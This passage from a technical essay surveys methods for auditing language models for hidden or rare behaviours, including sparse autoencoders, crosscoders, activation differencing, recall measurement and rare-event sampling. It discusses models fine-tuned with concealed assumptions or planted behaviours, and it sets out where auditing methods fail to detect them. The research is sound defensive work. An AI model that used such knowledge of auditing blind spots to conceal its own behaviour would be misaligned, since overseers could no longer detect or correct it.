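Here d is how often the latent fires across a collection of text. At equal strength, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one that fires on one token in ten. This weighting is a simple way to reduce the advantage of common latents, at least among those that already exist.

Information from the activations helped the auditor guess the user's gender, while the same kind of information from the original model did not. But the auditor did not have to discover that the secret was the user's gender, and it had only two options to choose from. The signal in the activations also depended on the prompt. When Cywiński and colleagues asked the model directly about the user's gender, it could refuse without using its information about the gender, and the signal appeared in only some responses.

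Other fine-tuned models reveal their training even on irrelevant text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over 10,000 random web texts. It does this separately for each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ fine-tuned − hⱼ original)

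For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, decoding this difference into words gave "stocks", "investments" and "high". An AI agent given such information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to interpret activations used the difference on an innocuous prompt to identify that a model had been trained on risky financial advice.

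If this worked for every behaviour, the choice of prompts would matter much less. However, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the traces to overfitting on very uniform data and reports that mixing in unrelated text mostly removes them. Cywiński and colleagues had mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the Gemma model's training to avoid such traces. An ordinary update uses varied data, so it may not leave clear traces either.

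Activations may not be necessary. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, and also recovers signs of fine-tuning from unrelated text. These scores contain more information than a sampled response, which shows only the token selected at each step. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* exaggerates the difference between the scores before and after training to make rare behaviours appear more often. If training raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, another increase by the same factor would take it to about 1%. Both methods still need access that many companies don't offer.

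#### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. It encodes both models' activations on the same text as one list of latents, then uses a separate decoder to rebuild each model's activations. Each latent therefore has two directions, d_A and d_B, whose lengths show which model it helps to rebuild:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 means that the latent is exclusive to model A, and a value near 0.5 means that both models share it.

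Training minimises the sum of the two models' reconstruction losses. Learning a shared feature reduces both losses, so a feature exclusive to one model is at a disadvantage, as if it were half as common. To counteract this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some latents for each model alone. On synthetic data, exclusive concepts still took longer to learn than shared ones, but the reserved latents shortened the delay. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two older designs, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually also produced more false alarms.

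Their best evidence for unsupervised discovery comes from comparing GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent they had not known to look for, which controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, while suppressing it made the model try to produce material it would normally refuse. Refusing over copyright depends on context, so this is some evidence that reading a model's activations can reveal the kind of behaviour that Kempf and colleagues' pipelines missed. In another comparison, they found latents for Chinese Communist Party positions in Qwen3 8B and for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, but earlier research had already led them to expect ideological differences.

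Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found the useful ones by searching the automatic labels for anything potentially concerning, a method that would miss an assumption that sounded harmless. The broad latent for Communist Party positions appeared in every training run, but those for American exceptionalism and for specific issues, such as Taiwan, appeared only in some. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had found that exclusive latents tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

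The most relevant limitation for the Gemma model is that Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble in early tests comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses this case by prioritising directions that change between the two models. It found a latent for the planted behaviour in all 10 fine-tuned models tested, compared with 6 for an earlier design and 4 or 5 for standard crosscoders. A latent counted as a success only if changing its strength affected the behaviour and its strongest examples matched that behaviour.

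This is a substantial improvement, but the tests covered false facts, harmful advice, secret words and preferences learned from apparently unrelated data. A simple average of activation differences often reveals these kinds of training. The tests did not include an assumption about the user, or a model trained mostly on unrelated chat. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also argues that existing comparisons between original and fine-tuned models fail to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors want to find. Access to activations would probably have helped someone who already suspected the Gemma model's assumption, but none of these experiments shows that an open-ended search would have found it.

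## How to measure which behaviours a method has missed

Bigger dictionaries, tilted losses and lower thresholds all produce more findings than standard methods do. Researchers disagree about whether the extra findings are real behaviours or noise. Settling this requires measuring both the share of a model's real behaviours that a method finds and the share of the method's findings that are real. Papers usually report scores that measure only the second, and sometimes measure it poorly.

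### What the usual scores leave out

An acceptance rate is the share of a method's findings that a judge confirms. If a method reports 20 behaviours and the judge accepts 18, the rate is 90% whether the model has 20 behaviours or 2,000. A method can also raise its rate by reporting only obvious behaviours.

Quality ratings also cover only what a method has reported, and they can be too generous. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping either the latents' directions or the patterns they respond to at or close to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of how interpretable latents are, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features.

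Reconstruction error reflects everything in the activations, but common features dominate it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

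The skewed distribution of frequencies helps explain this. The most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE could therefore miss more than half of the features with almost no loss in reconstruction. The test may be harsher than real conditions, since it packs 3,200 features into only 100 dimensions.

An SAE that reconstructs activations better can even learn worse features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on 16,384 artificial features. The Matching Pursuit SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. The Matryoshka SAE matched the true features best, although it reconstructed activations poorly.

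### Recall by frequency

The most direct measure of what a method misses is recall by frequency. Researchers start with a list of behaviours that they know the model has, sort them into bands by how often they occur, and calculate for each band

recall = known behaviours found / known behaviours in the band

Measuring recall separately for each frequency band matters because most lists contain more common behaviours than rare ones, so overall recall mostly reflects the common ones. Suppose a list has 80 common behaviours and 20 rare ones. Method A finds 72 of the common ones and 2 of the rare ones, while method B finds 60 and 12. Overall recall is 74% for A and 72% for B, although B finds six times as many rare behaviours.

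An early plot of recovery against frequency showed which chemical elements had a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues made the same kind of plot and found that all four types of SAE they tested recovered almost exclusively the most common features.

Measuring recall requires a rule for what counts as finding something. Researchers can compare a latent's direction with the true one when the features are artificial, but for behaviours they have to judge whether "uses more pipe characters" counts as finding "uses more tables". A loose rule favours methods that report many findings, because some will match by chance.

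The list itself is a bigger problem, because if it comes from behaviours people have already noticed, it will mostly contain ones that are easy to notice. A method could then have high recall in every band and still miss most of the subtle behaviours.

### Planting behaviours

Researchers can plant behaviours in a model by training it to show them, instead of relying on an existing list. They then know which behaviours a method should find, and can control how hard they are to find.

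A good test would separately vary how often a behaviour occurs, how strong it is when it does, and how widely its evidence is spread. For example, researchers could plant behaviours in 10%, 1% or 0.1% of responses, make them faint or obvious, and either confine them to one phrase or spread them over the whole answer, which gives 12 combinations. To keep spread separate from strength, they could adjust each pair of confined and spread versions until a judge who knows the behaviour recognises both equally often.

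The explanations of the skew predict different results on such a test. If dictionaries are too small, recall should depend mainly on frequency. If squared error is the problem, recall should be lower for faint behaviours than for obvious ones at the same frequency. If token-level codes favour words, recall should be lower for behaviours spread over a whole answer than for those confined to a phrase, even when both are common.

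The test would have to be fairly large. Even with 20 behaviours in each combination (240 in total), each recall figure would have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 responses would contain only about ten instances of each behaviour planted at 0.1%.

A test with planted behaviours would also need controls. In testing SAE benchmarks, Chanin included a perfect SAE built from the true features and three SAEs with random or shuffled weights. The equivalents here would be a method given the list of planted behaviours, to measure the highest possible recall, and a model with no planted behaviours, to count false alarms.

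No published study appears to have run this test on a language model, though several include parts of it. SynthSAEBench lets researchers adjust the frequency, size and correlation of artificial features, but in its standard version average size varies only between 4.0 and 5.0, so the effect of size is hard to see. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) comes closer to isolating frequency. It ranks artificial features at random and makes the frequency of the feature with rank r proportional to r^−β. Raising β makes the frequencies more unequal without changing the features' directions or sizes. Both benchmarks test features in isolated activations, so neither can show whether a method would detect a behaviour that spans a whole answer.

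*AuditBench* (2026) uses behaviours planted in language models. Its training material includes 40,000 synthetic documents about each behaviour, and a language model scores the strength of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 10. But the scoring uses only situations in which the behaviour should appear, so a score of 9 doesn't show whether the behaviour would appear in one ordinary conversation in ten or one in 10,000. The Gemma model's assumption about gender was also planted, but we can't separate the effects of frequency, strength and spread from a single miss.

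Even a well-designed test with planted behaviours might not predict how well a method finds natural ones. Narrow training can leave traces that make a planted behaviour unusually easy to find, and researchers can plant only behaviours they have thought of.

### Agreement between training runs

Another approach, which doesn't require a list, is to train the same SAE several times from different random starts and check which latents reappear. A latent that appears only once may be an artefact of that run.

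Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one and averaging the similarity of their directions:

agreement = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of pairs, aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions in pair i, and the pairing is the one that makes the total as large as possible. For TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, agreement was about 0.80 overall, but it varied considerably with frequency:

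| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Rare latents are less stable on average. If a correction adds many of them, reporting agreement by frequency would show whether the new ones recur. The overall agreement figure would mostly hide this, because the rarest frequency band contains less than 1% of the latents.

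But frequency is a poor guide to whether an individual latent will recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which latents would recur using only information from one run on Pythia-70M. They measured success by the chance that a stable latent gets a higher score than an unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Frequency alone reached 0.610, while six statistics together reached 0.869. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was how close a latent's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded latents were more stable, which was the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The weak result for frequency is compatible with the table, since similarity varied widely within most frequency bands.

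Stability also depends on the training settings. In the same experiments, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, but only 3.4% with 256. A rare latent may therefore fail to recur because the settings were poorly chosen.

It may also reflect something real that the SAE can divide in several ways. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also responded more to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

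Removing unstable latents did little damage to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. But the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, and Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that many of them are different descriptions of the same structure. Discarding every latent that doesn't recur would therefore remove some real information along with the noise.

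A single very large direction can also cause disagreement. When Delisle and Tan used a bypass to remove it in the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Agreement between runs can understate or overstate accuracy. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, the SAE had twice as many latents as there were true features. Its latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched the latents from another run with only 0.77, because different runs used the spare latents differently. Overstating accuracy is the more important error for discovery. Runs with the same data and loss share a bias towards common features, so they can agree perfectly while all missing the same behaviour.

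### How many findings are spurious

A method that searches tens of thousands of latents will, by chance, find some that appear related to almost anything. False discovery control limits the share of these chance matches among the accepted findings.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents' activations. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but no additional information about the property under study. A classifier gets both, and each latent's score is the size of its weight minus that of its copy:

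Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a latent is irrelevant, it should lose to its copy as often as it wins. The number of copies that win by some margin t therefore gives an estimate of how many originals won by that margin through luck. The method accepts latents with a score of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this method to 512 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 extracts from film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and it accepted 129 of them. At the 10% target, at most 11 copies can have scored higher than their originals by the margin required for acceptance, and about 13 of the accepted latents might be spurious. The 10% limit is an average over many possible analyses, so the true share in this analysis could be higher. The limit also depends on the copies being realistic, and Enkhbayar generated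 them from a Gaussian distribution, which is a rough fit for latents that are usually zero.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can also fail the test because its signal is weak, because another latent contains the same information, or because it has nothing to do with sentiment. Enkhbayar also kept only the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents before running any statistics, which excluded most of the rare ones.

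The knockoff method needs a label for each text, but the label doesn't have to name a behaviour. In model diffing, it could be which of the two models wrote the response. Knockoffs could then help researchers decide whether lowering the threshold for differences in firing rates lets in real changes or only noise, though they still could not show how many real changes remained below the threshold.

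### Estimating what has not appeared

Two statistical tools give some information about behaviours absent from a sample. One estimates what share of the model's future output will show behaviours not yet seen. The other puts an upper bound on how common a particular unseen behaviour is.

Suppose a labeller assigns each of 1,000 responses to one behaviour, and 40 behaviours appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future responses that will show an unseen behaviour is

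number of behaviours seen once / number of responses = 40/1,000 = 4%

According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the estimator while working on the Enigma code. I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, later forgot Turing's simple justification for it.

One way to justify the estimate is to consider a behaviour with rate p. The chance that it appears exactly once in n responses is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate on average. The chance that it is absent from the sample and then appears in the next response is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is nearly the same for a rare behaviour. Summing each quantity over all behaviours gives the result, and this doesn't require knowing how many behaviours there are.

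The estimate can be quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error that holds for any distribution:

error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

Here N is the number of responses and γ is the chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, the error could be as large as 16 percentage points, so the true value behind the 4% estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The error is usually much smaller than this worst case, but guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 257,000 responses.

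Good–Turing also doesn't estimate how many behaviours make up the missing 4%. There could be 40 that each occur in 1 of 1,000 responses, or 4,000 that each occur in 1 of 100,000. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate the number of items, such as theorems, that a model could produce but hasn't yet. The estimate depends on how far the method extrapolates, because the expected number of new items never falls as the hypothetical sample grows.

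The other tool applies when a specific behaviour has not appeared in n independent responses. Setting the chance of that, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the rate p gives a 95% upper bound of

p ≤ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 responses without the behaviour, its rate is probably below 0.3%. That still allows up to three million instances in a billion responses.

The bound is for one behaviour chosen in advance. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) bound how common the most frequent unseen behaviour could be. With M possible behaviours and n responses, a simple 95% bound is ln(M/0.05)/n, which is 0.76% for 100 behaviours and 1,000 responses. They also prove that if the number of possible behaviours is unlimited, a useful bound cannot depend on the sample size alone and must use the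 counts of the behaviours that did appear.

A clean result is also weak evidence about rates much lower than 1/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much 520 harmless responses lower the odds that a model's rate of harm is p rather than p/2. The odds fall by a factor of about 14 if p is 1%, but only about 1.3 if p is 0.1%.

The samples also need to be independent. If 1,000 responses come from ten prompts repeated 100 times each, and the behaviour depends entirely on the prompt, there are effectively only ten samples, and the upper bound is 26%. Neither tool accounts for a change in the kind of prompt, so sampling ordinary chats reveals little about what an agent does with access to a company's files.

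The most serious limitation is that the judge can miss instances of a behaviour. If it recognises only a fraction s of them, the upper bound becomes 3/(ns). With 1,000 responses, a judge that recognises half of the instances doubles the bound to 0.6%. As s approaches zero, the bound becomes too large to rule out any rate, so 1,000 clean responses provide no evidence about a behaviour that the judge can't recognise.

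Good–Turing's errors are harder to notice. If a labeller records every flattering answer as "helpful", flattery never appears as a category, however common it is. It doesn't add to the 4% either, because the estimate covers only categories that the labeller could have recorded. Splitting one behaviour into several categories has the opposite effect and inflates the estimate. If 30 of the 40 behaviours seen once are different wordings of common ones, the corrected estimate is 1%. Colombi and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics, where sequencing errors add many rare species to the count that don't exist.

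### Studying a rare behaviour once it has a name

If someone has named a behaviour and can test for it, they don't have to wait for it to appear in a random sample. Several methods from 2026 steer the search towards the behaviour, and some then correct for the steering to estimate its true rate.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a number φ(x) that measures some property of a text x, and sample from a tilted version of the model's distribution:

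p_λ(x) ∝ e^(−λφ(x)) p(x)

A negative λ makes texts with a high φ more likely. The sampler repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the change according to the formula. Each text then gets a weight that undoes the effect of λ.

They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, using a formula for reading difficulty as φ. With roughly the same number of generated tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Unexpectedly, many of the texts that scored as hardest were highly repetitive rather than sophisticated, and the model assigned them quite high probabilities. One repeated "ru" more than 50 times in a row.

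In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search over prompts instead of responses. They draw prompts from a fixed random distribution, keep the 10% that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate variations on these, and repeat. The probability of the final behaviour is the product of the probabilities at each stage.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated the chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Three stages each kept 10%, and 33.5% of the last set reached the target, which gives

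0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴

This took 3,700 responses. Direct sampling would have produced about one example in the same number. The prompts were random strings of tokens from a smaller model's vocabulary, so the figure is not a rate for real users. In tests on other models, changing the smaller model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

A researcher may also want realistic examples of a rare behaviour, not just its rate. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) test whether a method can generate such examples with little compute while keeping them representative of how the model behaves. They sampled a billion responses from a small Qwen model and chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

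No method produced faithful examples with little compute. Methods that used prompts or adjusted the model's activations stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, while fine-tuning on real examples needed about a million to catch up. The model swore in about 1 in 18,000 answers to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged". In a real example, the model swore while trying to explain the phrase, but an example produced by adjusting activations was mostly strings of meaningless letters.

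All these methods need a test for the behaviour before they start, such as a readability formula, a token count or a search for particular words, and nobody can write such a test for a behaviour that hasn't been discovered.

Rare-event methods can still help after a behaviour has been discovered. A discovery method might find two odd responses in a large sample, which is too few to estimate how often the behaviour occurs or to see what forms it takes. A good sampler could produce hundreds more, enough to form clusters or seed a specialised SAE. If those examples are unrealistic, however, the clusters and latents will reflect the sampler's biases instead of the model's behaviour.
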